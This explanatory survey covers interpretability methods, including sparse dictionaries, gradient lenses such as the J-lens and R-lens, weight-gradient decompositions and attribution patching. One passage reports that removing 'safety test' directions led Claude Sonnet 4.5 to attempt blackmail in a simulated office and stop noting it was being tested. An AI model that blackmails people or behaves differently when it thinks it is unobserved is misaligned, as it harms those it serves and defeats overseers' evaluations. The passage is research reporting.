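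*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* goes further and argues that a model's features need not form a dictionary for its activations. In the three-neuron layer, for example, later layers can get x² by taking the dot product of the activations with (1, 2, 2), but the activation vectors are not built from multiples of that direction. At x = 2, the vector is (2, 1, 0). A method that looks for parts that add up to the activations therefore cannot be expected to find the direction (1, 2, 2).

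### Is a readable approximation enough?

Some researchers reply that a dictionary doesn't have to match the network's own features to be useful. If an SAE finds "red square" and "red circle" when the network uses "red", an analyst still learns that the network represents colour and shape. Adding up the effects of the two compound features should also recover the effect of "red". On this view, the network has no human concepts, and the researcher's job is to translate what it does into terms people understand. Different levels of detail may even be an advantage.

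The critics answer that the same defence would work for neurons, since neurons describe a layer's activations without any error and every feature the network uses is some combination of them. One could work out the right combinations by studying later layers, but the decomposition itself is supposed to find them.

This answer seems mathematically right but gives too little weight to usefulness. An exact list of neuron activations may be unreadable, and participants in Colin and colleagues' study recognised directions more reliably than neurons. A readable latent that fires on the right inputs may be enough for monitoring, but it isn't enough to explain how the network computes its answer.

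Another reply is that researchers can test for features the network ignores by removing a latent, or adding its direction to the activations, and checking whether the output changes. They can then set aside latents that have no effect. Even if this doesn't find the right features directly, a reliable test would help researchers compare and improve methods.

The critics agree that interventions provide some evidence, but doubt that they provide enough. Researchers often don't know what the output should be after an intervention, so they can't easily tell whether the change was the right one. Intervening on a direction that is merely close to one of the network's features will also affect the output, and intervening on a dormant direction can too.

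Neither side regards the argument as decisive. Defenders see a layer's activations as a good place to start, since later layers have to compute from them. The critics concede that their examples don't prove the approach will fail. They recommend including information about later computation in the fit, as end-to-end SAEs and transcoders do, though they expect the basic versions of those methods to have some of the same faults.

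### Fifteen dictionaries for one astronomy model

In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested whether latents that look right can control what a network does. The network was AION-1, a transformer that estimates properties of galaxies, such as brightness and distance. Its inputs can include an image and a detection mask, which marks where the survey's software found an object. Moving the mask by 25 pixels without changing the image changed the brightness estimate by a median of 79%.

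Kendiukhov then tried to undo the damage by adding a vector to the activations halfway through the encoder, and measured recovery, the share of the lost brightness that returned. The simplest candidate vector was the difference in means, which is the average activation vector with correct masks minus the average with displaced masks.

The other candidates came from 15 SAEs, which Kendiukhov trained on the same 576,000 activation vectors. The SAEs had 2,048, 8,192 or 32,768 latents, with 16, 32 or 64 active at a time. Some differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. From each SAE, Kendiukhov took the latents that fired much more with correct masks than with displaced ones and combined them into a steering vector. Every steering vector had the same length, so no method could do better just by changing the activations by a larger amount.

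| Source of the vector | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 13.4% |
| 15 sparse dictionaries | 26.0% to 74.7%, median 52.2% |
| Difference in means | 64.3% |
| PCA with 16, 32 or 64 components | 68.1%, 72.4%, 73.4% |

All 15 dictionaries beat the random direction, so their latents carried relevant information. But only two beat the difference in means, which takes one subtraction to compute, and only one beat PCA.

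Reconstruction error did not reveal this. The SAE with 8,192 latents and 32 active left 3.2% of the variance unexplained, compared with 24.2% for PCA with 32 components. Yet it recovered only 31.5% of the lost brightness. The SAE with the best reconstruction recovered 53.5%. The best SAE for steering reconstructed less accurately than most, and only 10.5% of its latents ever fired.

The random seed mattered about as much as the design. Three SAEs, each with 2,048 latents and 32 active, all left 4.9% of the variance unexplained, but they recovered 62.8%, 63.9% and 45.5%. A researcher who trained only one SAE could have found the dictionary roughly equal to the difference in means or clearly worse, depending on whether it was the first or the third.

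The difference in means and PCA also use only activations, so the result doesn't show that activations are a poor fitting target. It is better evidence against picking a few latents from a sparse dictionary because they respond to the property of interest, then expecting them to control it. Choosing latents by their measured effects might have worked better, and Kendiukhov lists not doing so among the study's limits. The tests also covered only one layer of one model and a contrast known in advance. SAEs are meant to be most useful when the researcher doesn't yet know what to look for, and a difference in means can't be computed without two groups to compare.

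### How much changes between seeds

Seeds matter in other networks too, though how much depends on what researchers measure. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. It counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run's SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many latents appeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group appeared in almost none.

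Removing unstable latents affected the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for how rarely they fire. Unstable latents more often responded to surface details such as fragments of words. They also spanned similar regions of activation space in each run, even though the individual directions differed. This fits the critics' second argument, that the SAEs find structure in the same region but divide it differently.

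Matching directions may still overstate how well SAEs agree. In two image networks, Li paired latents from SAEs trained with different seeds, removed each latent separately, and compared the resulting changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was no more than half the size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the network, layer and dictionary size. Some pairs failed because their latents pointed the same way but fired on different parts of an image. No pairs passed when Li shuffled them, so matched latents do have more similar effects than random pairs.

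Better training can reduce the variation. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) replaces the SAE's encoder with a separate search for the best codes on each input, and finds that dictionaries then agree more closely between seeds. Vafaii and colleagues also search on each input, which Bricken and colleagues had avoided for fear of finding features that the network can't access. The newer results ease that worry somewhat, since Vafaii and colleagues' dictionary scored 0.827, compared with 0.756 for Gemma Scope, in a test of changing one represented attribute while leaving others alone.

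Agreement between seeds still wouldn't show that a dictionary matches the network. In the coloured shapes example, the compounds have the lower penalty whatever the seed, so every run could learn "red square" even if the network uses "red" and "square" separately.

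## Decomposing gradients to find what would change the output

Collecting a table of gradients takes one more step than collecting a table of activations. The researcher runs the network on an input, picks an output y to explain, and applies backpropagation, the algorithm also used in training. Backpropagation works backwards from y through the layers to compute the gradient of y with respect to every unit in a single pass. Repeating this for many inputs gives a table with one gradient vector g per input. Each vector has an entry for every unit, even those that are silent on that input.

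### PCA on a table of gradients

Suppose we push the activations a small distance ε along a direction v of length 1. The output changes by about ε(g·v), so the average squared change over all inputs is ε² times

vᵀGv, where G is the average of ggᵀ

PCA on the gradient table, without subtracting the average row, finds the direction v along which a small push of fixed size changes the output most, measured by the mean squared change over the rows. It then finds the best direction perpendicular to v, and so on. This ranks directions by their effect on the output rather than by how much the activations vary along them.

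The three-neuron layer that computes x² shows the difference. Its output is y = h₁ + 2h₂ + 2h₃, and PCA on its activations gave a first direction 36 degrees away from (1, 2, 2). The gradient of y is (1, 2, 2) on every input, so PCA on gradients recovers the right direction exactly. This still works if later layers transform y. If the network goes on to compute z = y², the chain rule gives z a gradient of 2y × (1, 2, 2):

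| x | Activations | y | Gradient of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | (2, 4, 4) |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 4 | (8, 16, 16) |
| 3 | (3, 2, 1) | 9 | (18, 36, 36) |

Every row is a multiple of (1, 2, 2), although no row of activations is, apart from the row of zeros.

The example is easy because only one direction matters. If an output depends on the activations through five directions, all its gradients lie in the five-dimensional space that those directions span. PCA can find that space, but it returns perpendicular directions, and the five that the network uses may not be perpendicular. If different inputs rely on different directions, a sparse dictionary is more likely than PCA to separate them. The table also covers only the chosen output, y, so a direction that affects some other output but not y gets a gradient of zero.

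### Reading and writing directions

A direction found from gradients has a different meaning from one found from activations, even when both concern the same feature. Suppose a layer has two units and stores two features. The first adds a multiple of (1, 0) to the activations and the second adds a multiple of (0.6, 0.8). If their strengths are a and b, then

h = a(1, 0) + b(0.6, 0.8) = (a + 0.6b, 0.8b)

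These two vectors are writing directions, which describe what each feature puts into the layer. To measure a, we take the dot product of h with the first feature's reading direction, (1, −0.75). This gives exactly a, because the dot product of (1, −0.75) with (1, 0) is 1 and with (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Using the writing direction (1, 0) instead would give a + 0.6b, which includes interference from the second feature. The reading direction for the second feature is (0, 1.25).

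A feature's reading direction is a poor choice for writing that feature. Adding (1, −0.75) to the activations raises a by 1.56 instead of 1 and lowers b by 1.25 × 0.75, or about 0.94, so an attempt to strengthen the first feature also weakens the second. Adding (1, 0) raises a by 1 and leaves b unchanged.

Gradients are reading directions. If later layers use only the first feature, so that y = a, then y = (1, −0.75)·h and its gradient is (1, −0.75). For a step of a given length, moving along the gradient raises y the most. A step of length 1 raises y by 1.25 along the gradient, compared with 1 along (1, 0). But the gradient of y doesn't show how the same step changes b. To predict how strengthening a feature affects y, we need both the gradient and the feature's writing direction. Their dot product is the rate at which y changes as the feature gets stronger.

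When there are more features than units, there may be no vector that reads one feature without interference from the others. If there isn't, the network's reading directions will pick up some interference, and so will the directions recovered by any method.

### The Jacobian lens

Gradients of many outputs can supply a whole dictionary. The word directions in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues, come from such a method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, which Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announced on 6 July 2026. For each layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues compute how a change in the residual stream there affects the stream at the end of the network:

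J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here t is the token whose vector changes, and t′ is the same token or any later one. The average covers such pairs of positions in 1,000 passages of 128 tokens. If the stream has d coordinates, J_ℓ is a d × d matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the average rate at which final coordinate i changes as coordinate j at layer ℓ changes.

Each passage needs d backward passes, one for each final coordinate, but far fewer than 1,000 passages are enough. Gurnee and colleagues found that a lens built from ten passages outperformed two older methods. They usually measured the effect on the second-to-last layer, because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

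To express these effects in words, the lens multiplies J_ℓ by the unembedding matrix W_U, which gives one row v_t for each token t in the vocabulary. This row is roughly the average gradient of t's logit at the current or later positions in the text, so moving the activations along v_t makes the model more likely to output t at some point. To read an activation vector h, the lens computes softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓh)), where norm is the model's rescaling step and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Apart from the rescaling, each token's score is the dot product v_t·h. The tokens with the highest scores form a short description of h.

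For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 give "spider" a high score. The word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The older logit lens applies W_U directly to the intermediate stream, which is equivalent to setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix. This works reasonably well near the end of the network but badly before that. The tuned lens trains a linear map for each layer to predict the model's final output. It predicts that output better than the J-lens, but it tends to miss intermediate steps. On a prompt asking for the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards (Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100 by depth), while the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

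In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, Neel Nanda explains why gradients do better here. A map trained to predict the final stream learns whatever tends to follow from the current activations, including the results of later computation. A gradient measures the effect of a change too small to trigger much additional computation, so it stays closer to what the activations already contain.

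Averaging gradients over prompts separates a model's general tendency to say a word from effects specific to one prompt, but it can also hide an effect completely. Suppose y = h₁h₂, where h₂ is 1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the rest. The gradient with respect to h₁ is h₂, which averages to zero even though changing h₁ changes y on every input. PCA on gradients would still find h₁ because it uses the average squared gradient, which is 1.

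The average also runs over all distances between the two tokens. In *J-space, open models*, Elie measured the effect of a change at different distances in six open models. The effect on the next token was at most a quarter of the immediate effect. For a middle layer of one Qwen model, the effect 96 tokens away was 56% as strong as the effect 12 tokens away in 128-token passages, but only 26% as strong in 4,096-token passages. The exact figures deserve caution because an AI agent designed and ran most of these experiments, and Elie disclaims expertise in the field.

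### Expressing activations in gradient directions

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has coordinates, so there are many ways to write an activation vector as a combination of lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues look for a sparse one:

h ≈ Σ c_t v_t, with every c_t ≥ 0 and at most k of them above zero

Usually k is 25 or less, and the combination is found with gradient pursuit, which adds a few vectors at a time. The result is less repetitive than a list of the highest-scoring tokens, because once "spider" is in the combination, "spiders" adds little.

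This decomposition has the same form as the sparse dictionaries in the previous section, and its codes are also fitted to the activations. But its dictionary comes from gradients and never changes to improve the fit, so it fits badly. Across the middle layers, about 25 lens vectors improve the reconstruction by more than random directions would, and together they account for at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explain. That score would be a failure for an SAE, but for the J-lens it means only that most of the variation in the stream lies outside the directions that make the model say particular words.

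Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the set of points that such sparse combinations can reach. The same procedure can describe other vectors in the stream, such as an SAE's directions or a neuron's output weights.

The weights provide some evidence that these directions matter to later layers. In the middle of the network, the next MLP layer amplified lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, but amplified the output directions of individual neurons about as much as random ones. This measurement tests each direction without the rest of the residual stream, so it only approximates what happens on real text.

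### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether the model uses a lens direction, Gurnee and colleagues exchange two concepts. They put the lens vectors for the source and target tokens into a matrix V = [v_s v_t], find the amounts c = V⁺h that best rebuild h from the two vectors, swap the two amounts, and add the difference back:

h_new = h + V(c_swapped − c)

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. If the lens vectors were (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the rows of V⁺ would be (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), the same reading directions as before. An activation of (2, 0) would contain 2 of the first lens vector and none of the second, so the swap would turn it into (1.2, 1.6). The procedure therefore handles the overlap between the lens vectors correctly, but a deeper problem remains. Lens vectors are averaged gradients, so they are reading directions, yet the swap uses them as writing directions.

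Nanda expects this to matter more for interventions than for reading. If a lens vector is only roughly aligned with a concept's direction, removing the vector removes only part of the concept, and adding it also adds the error.

Even so, many swaps worked. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, swapping that step for another changed the top answer as predicted in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

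Swaps of the middle step (the animal) took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer. This is evidence against a simpler explanation, that the vector for "spider" overlaps with the one for "8", so that swapping the animals directly swaps the answers. If that were the case, both kinds of swap should start to work at the same depth.

In another test, Gurnee and colleagues started from a direction computed from activations instead of gradients. For each middle step, such as "China", they averaged the activations over prompts that implied it in different ways and subtracted the average for all the middle steps. They split this difference into a sparse combination of 25 lens vectors, which held roughly 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. They then swapped each part separately on 90 questions.

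| What they swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| Original lens vectors | 60% |
| Lens part of the averaged activations | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's lens coordinates held fixed | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder worked mainly by causing later layers to produce the lens directions. This is stronger evidence than the results from tests where the model had to name a concept, because here the concept was never part of the answer.

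Other swaps were less reliable. Gurnee and colleagues made the same replacement, such as France with China, in prompts about different facts, including capitals, languages and continents. Across 16 kinds of question, 76 of 192 swaps gave the right new answer, and doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present along their lens vectors before the swap. Number words did worst, perhaps because the model stores small numbers in directions that don't match their tokens.

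Even a strong lens reading does not show that the model is using the concept on that input. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages in recognisable languages and swapped each passage's language for another in the lens coordinates. When they swapped Spanish for French, the model identified a Spanish passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author in its language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The word for the language appeared in the lens about as often in both cases. Averaging over thousands of contexts can find a direction that often affects the output, but a researcher has to intervene to learn whether it does so in a particular context.

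Gurnee and colleagues got a similar result when they removed many directions at once. At each token, they removed the ten strongest lens vectors, except those for words the model was about to output. Doing this across a wide range of layers reduced accuracy almost to zero on questions that require an intermediate step, but barely affected accuracy on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification. Accuracy on school maths problems fell less when the model wrote out its working.

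When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions associated with signs of a safety test, Sonnet 4.5 showed harmful tendencies that included blackmail. In a simulated office where it could threaten an executive, attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs, and the share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Nanda points out that the removal may simply have stopped the model from writing that it was being tested, which would itself affect what it wrote next. The result still shows that the directions influence behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about the model's unspoken reasoning.

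### Replications on open models

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated much of the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 passages. Their results resembled Anthropic's for prompts in other languages and prompts with misspelled words, but not for poetry or arithmetic. Nanda thinks the differences may reflect mistakes in the replication or a weaker model. On questions with a middle step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. Nanda attributes this to the questions being too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris that the model may represent in closely related directions. That is plausible, but the central result is still less well supported for models other than Claude.

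The J-lens did worse on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. According to *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the logit lens ranked the correct answer higher than the J-lens did in all 11 layers tested, even when the J-lens was built from 150 sequences. This is partly unsurprising, since the J-lens was also the worst of the three lenses at predicting Sonnet 4.5's next token. But on GPT-2 it also did worse than the logit lens on a task where it should have had the advantage. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether small models have the structure that the J-lens is meant to detect.

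The lens is also limited to single tokens in the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, has no token of its own, so the lens can show only "prompt" and "injection" separately. A list of tokens doesn't show how the concepts relate either, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to one thought or to three.

### Correcting the backward pass

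In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the J-lens mostly returns meaningless tokens. Either those layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or the gradients become too inaccurate as they propagate back from the end of the network. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (2026) tests the second explanation by changing how backpropagation treats three operations. The changes come from layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of rules for dividing credit for an output among the parts of a network.

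Normalisation divides the stream by a measure of its size. An ordinary gradient includes each coordinate's effect on that size, but one of the R-lens's rules is to treat the size as a constant.

The R-lens also changes the gradient of SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies a number z by sigmoid(z), a factor between 0 and 1. The R-lens treats this factor as a constant, so it uses sigmoid(z) in place of the true slope. At z = −1.28, for instance, SiLU outputs −0.28, but its curve is flat there, so the ordinary gradient is zero. The R-lens uses 0.22 instead, and multiplying this by z gives the output of −0.28.

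The remaining rule applies where an MLP layer multiplies two numbers a and b. Multiplying each number by its gradient gives ab both times, so adding the results counts the product twice. The R-lens instead assigns half of the product to each number.

These changes alter only the gradients, so the forward pass and the model's outputs stay the same, according to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection of fitted lenses. Strictly speaking, though, the results are no longer gradients, because the SiLU rule measures what a unit contributes at its current value. This brings the R-lens closer to an attribution method.

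The R-lens often found concepts much earlier. On the word "sushi", in a question about the capital of the country where it originated, "Japan" appeared at layer 2 instead of layer 14. On "Jordan", in a sentence about Michael Jordan, "basketball" appeared at layer 4 instead of layer 20. To test whether the models used these directions, the same work removed them on 30 questions with a middle step. On nearly all the models, removing the R-lens direction for the middle step reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens direction. The exceptions were the two smaller mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights on each token, when the directions were removed from only the first half of the layers.

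The R-lens did not read concepts better than the J-lens on the smallest models, but its advantage grew with model size. For the larger models, the results are evidence that some early layers contain readable concepts, but they don't show that all early layers do. Most of the concepts that the R-lens reveals in early layers also appear with the J-lens in later layers.

In October 2026, Anthropic described the J++ lens, a version from a project led by Kola Ayonrinde. The J-lens gives every token position equal weight in its average, including those with very noisy gradients. The J++ lens instead groups similar activations at each layer, computes a separate Jacobian for each group, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights. These weights mostly discard the groups that give poor readings. The J++ lens also uses the R-lens rules and filters out spurious tokens.

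In Anthropic's tests, the J++ lens found the model's intermediate steps more reliably than either of the other two. The separate Jacobians help to clean the average, but the finished lens still has one matrix per layer, so it applies the same directions to every input.

### Gradients with respect to weights

A researcher can also ask how the output would change if the network's weights changed. Each row of the table then has one entry per weight, often millions, and covers many layers at once. For a layer that computes a = Wx, the entries have a simple form:

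∂y/∂W_ij = (∂y/∂a_i) × x_j

Each entry of a weight gradient is the gradient at the receiving unit times the incoming activation, x_j. If x_j is zero, changing the weight has no immediate effect. A weight gradient therefore contains some information about which units were active, which a gradient with respect to activations does not directly record.

An early method of this kind came from Matena and Raffel, in *NPEFF* (2023), short for non-negative per-example Fisher factorisation. For each input x, it starts from the Fisher information matrix

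F(x) = average of ∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ

where the gradients are with respect to the weights and the average gives each possible answer y the probability that the model assigns to it. F(x) predicts how much a small weight change δ will alter the model's answers on that input: the shift in probabilities, measured by KL divergence, is about ½δᵀF(x)δ. NPEFF approximates every F(x) as a sum of shared components, with coefficients that cannot be negative. A simpler version keeps only the diagonal of each matrix, which holds averages of squared gradients, and the problem becomes ordinary non-negative matrix factorisation.

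Full matrices would be far too large to store, so Matena and Raffel kept only the largest gradient entries for each input. They also scaled every matrix to the same norm, because otherwise unusual inputs with large gradients dominated the components.

They applied the method to two language classifiers and ResNet-50. One component picked out pairs of questions that asked the same thing about different places, such as eye hospitals in Kolkata and in Pune. Others picked out yellow vehicles and striped animals. To check whether the components reflected the model's processing, they changed the weights along a component's direction and compared the effect on its 128 strongest examples with the effect on 10,000 random ones. For a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the median component's examples shifted 7.64 times as much as the random ones.

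They also used a transformer compiled from a known program, so they could look up which concepts it used. With 32 components, 30 had top examples that all shared at least one of those concepts. With 128 components, 92 did.

Repairing a model proved harder. Matena and Raffel found 48 components linked to frequent mistakes and changed the weights along each one, but only four of the changes raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point. This is partly because squaring a gradient removes its sign, so the components show where a change would matter but not which direction it should take.

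### Gradient Atoms

In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser (2026) keeps the sign and fits a sparse dictionary to the gradients themselves. The model was Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned on 5,000 instruction-answer pairs by training 2.2 million added weights. For each pair, Rosser computed the gradient of the loss, which is lower when the model assigns the training answer a higher probability. Pairs that would change the weights in similar ways have similar gradients.

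Some weight changes affect the loss far more than others and would dominate a decomposition fitted directly to the gradients. To prevent this, Rosser estimated the Fisher matrix for the whole training set and kept 50 of its main directions in each of 136 parts of the model. Rosser then divided each gradient's component along a direction by the square root of that direction's Fisher value, so that a step of a given size changes the loss by a similar amount in any direction. This reduced each gradient to 6,800 numbers, which Rosser scaled to length 1 and decomposed into 500 directions, or atoms. The most similar earlier work that Rosser cites, ELROND, applies PCA and sparse autoencoders to gradients in image generators.

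The atoms sorted training examples by task more than by topic. The clearest ones covered short factual questions, grammar correction, yes-or-no questions, arithmetic and classification. Rosser scored each atom by the average cosine similarity between the original gradients of its 20 strongest examples. Most atoms were noise or broad mixtures, with 457 of the 500 scoring below 0.1 and only 5 scoring above 0.5.

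An atom is also a weight change, so Rosser could convert it back to the original weights and apply it. Five atoms gave these results on 100 prompts each, at the best strength and sign for each effect:

| Behaviour | Atom's similarity score | Before | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code blocks | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
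| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The bulleted lists are the best evidence that an atom can capture a specific behaviour. Suppressing a behaviour is less convincing evidence, because damaging the model can also suppress it. At high strengths, the yes-or-no atom made the model incoherent, and the atom for missing input made it reply "Okay." to incomplete requests. The similarity score poorly predicted how strongly an atom would affect its behaviour. The atom with the highest score of the five had a much smaller effect than the one for bulleted lists. The tests also detected behaviours by simple text patterns, so they measured formatting better than less superficial behaviours.

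### Triggers, saturation and large changes

Since gradient directions don't show what triggers them, each of these methods has to get that information elsewhere. The J-lens takes its names from the vocabulary and needs an activation vector to tell whether a concept is present. For NPEFF and Gradient Atoms, a person or a model has to look at the examples with the highest coefficients.

Saturation is harder to repair, because it can remove a direction from the table altogether. Attention gives a good example. Suppose an attention layer chooses between two earlier tokens, and s is the difference between their scores. The first token receives a share of attention equal to

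w = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

which has a slope of w(1 − w). At s = 7, the first token receives 99.9% of the attention, and the slope is only 0.0009. A unit that helps to set s therefore has a tiny gradient, even if the answer depends entirely on which token the layer attends to. Lowering s by 14 would give the second token 99.9% instead. The gradient predicts a shift of about 1.3 percentage points.

Gurnee and colleagues tried a version of the J-lens that holds attention patterns fixed and so ignores effects that come from changing them. It sometimes gave directions with larger causal effects than the standard version did, which suggests that gradients through attention scores sometimes add more noise than information. But this version always misses a unit that affects the output only by redirecting attention. Finding such a unit requires making the large change, or following the gradient along the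 whole path from one score to the other.

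## Computing attributions: choosing the output, the baseline and the method

An attribution estimates how much of an output came from a unit, compared with some other state of the unit. A researcher can't simply record it while the network runs, but has to choose the output, the comparison and the method of estimation. Each choice changes the table of attributions, and a dictionary fitted to that table can't recover what the choice left out.

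### Which output to explain

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* studies how GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". If the explained output is the logit for "Mary", the attributions show what raised that logit. Some of the credited units detect that a name should come next and raise the logit for "John" just as much. Others may raise every logit equally, which doesn't change the model's probabilities.

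Subtracting the logit for "John" from the logit for "Mary" removes the contributions of both kinds of unit, so the attributions show why one name's logit is higher than the other's. A unit that adds 2 to both logits has an attribution of 2 for the single logit and 0 for the difference. Some irrelevant influences remain. "John" is the more common word, and GPT-2 small has a fixed bias towards it of about 1 logit, which is large compared with a total difference of about 3. Nanda cancels this bias by averaging over prompts with the names swapped.

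A logit difference needs a plausible wrong answer, which open-ended text often lacks. Entropy can be used without one, and its attributions show what made the model more or less certain, whichever answer it favoured. A unit that strengthens the leading answer lowers the entropy, so its attribution is negative. *Beyond Patching* (2026) argues for another measure, the KL divergence between the model's original output probabilities and those after a change, which researchers also often use to judge explanations. This divergence is at its minimum at the original activations, where its gradient is zero, so the gradients have to be computed elsewhere, such as at points on the way to a baseline.

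The explained output can also be an activation inside the network. An earlier analysis of how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists found an important latent for "the next item in a sequence", but nothing that fed into it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, used that latent's activation as the explained output and found latents for particular numbers, which fed latents for lists of numbers, which in turn fed latents for increasing sequences. The earlier analysis missed these latents because it scored units only by their effect on the final logits.

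### What to compare a unit with

Suppose a unit has an activation of 5 and a constant gradient of 2. Its attribution depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Unit's value there | Attribution | What the attribution measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10 | everything the unit added |
| Average over many inputs | 4 | 2 | what was unusual about this input |
| Contrasting prompt | 5 | 0 | what differs between the two prompts |

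Zero is a natural baseline for SAE latents, which are off on most inputs. Mueller considers zero harder to justify for other units, because it may be far from any value they normally take. An average activation can be just as unnatural a baseline. If the activations of two units always lie on a circle, their average is the centre of the circle, which the network never produces.

A contrasting prompt supplies baseline activations that the network does produce. In the example about John and Mary, the contrasting prompt changes only who gives the bag. Mary now gives it, so the correct answer becomes "John". *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a neuron then gets a large attribution only if its activation differs between the prompts and the output is sensitive to that difference. This isolates the units that track who gave the bag, but it hides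 how the model predicts that a name should come next, because both prompts require one.

Such pairs are easy to write for sentences built from a template, but *Beyond Patching* notes that they are much harder to write for natural text or for behaviour that takes several steps. This leaves zero or an average as the baseline for many of the behaviours people most want to explain.

### Exact effects and linear estimates

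The most direct method is to change the unit and run the network again. Ablation sets the unit to zero or to its average, and activation patching sets it to its value on the contrasting prompt. Both give the exact effect of that one replacement, but they need a separate run for every unit.

Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once:

attribution of unit i = (hᵢ − h′ᵢ) × gᵢ

Here h′ᵢ is the unit's baseline value. With a baseline of zero, the formula reduces to activation times gradient. The calculation needs one forward pass for each prompt and one backward pass. Nanda estimates that patching every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL would take about 30,000 times as much compute.

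This linear estimate works best for small changes. In GPT-2 small, Nanda found it accurate for attention heads and most layer outputs, but poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. It can fail much more widely. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.006 between the estimate and activation patching for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, using the same kind of sentence.

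*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of attribution patching's error to how later layers respond to the patched activation. The curvature of the unit's own activation function hardly predicts the error. In GPT-2, attribution patching underestimates one attention head's effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th, while activation patching ranks it 7th. A researcher who kept only the top 20 heads by attribution patching would discard it.

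Their remedy adds the next term of the Taylor series, ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of y. When this term is large relative to the estimate, the estimate is unreliable. In one test, correcting only the components with a large term gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line h(t) = h′ + t(h − h′), which runs from the baseline h′ to the actual activations h as t goes from 0 to 1. The attribution of unit i is

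IGᵢ = (hᵢ − h′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂hᵢ dt, with the gradient taken at h(t)

These attributions add up to the change in the output. By the chain rule, y changes along the path at the rate

dy/dt = Σ (hᵢ − h′ᵢ) × ∂y/∂hᵢ

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives y(h) − y(h′), and integrating the right side gives Σ IGᵢ, so the two are equal. This property is called completeness. The proof still holds if the network has kinks, such as those in a ReLU, as long as the path only crosses them.

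In practice, researchers replace the integral with an average over a number of steps. Melander and colleagues used 10 steps, while *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests 20 to 300. With too few steps, the attributions add up only approximately.

In the proof, all the units in a layer change together. If only one unit changes, the sum has a single term, so the integrated gradient equals the exact effect of patching that unit. Zhang and Wang use it this way as a more accurate substitute for attribution patching. They measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Ten integration steps reduced the error from 18.1% to 3.3% for GPT-2 on sentences like the one about John and Mary. For factual recall in Gemma 2 2B, the error fell only from 51.7% to 40.6%, and their own correction stopped improving at almost the same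 figure. Since two different approximations left almost the same error, the cause is probably something other than too few steps.

### Changing the backward pass

RelP (relevance patching) uses the attribution patching formula but replaces the gradient with one from layerwise relevance propagation. It applies the same three rules as the R-lens and also treats attention weights as constants. Jafari and colleagues found that RelP raised the correlation for GPT-2 Large from 0.006 to 0.956 while still needing only one backward pass.

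The rules also give completeness without integrating along a path. They make every step linear except the products inside the MLP layers. Activation times gradient is exact for the linear steps, and halving the gradient at the products prevents double counting. This argument only works for a network without added constants, because no unit can receive the credit for a constant.

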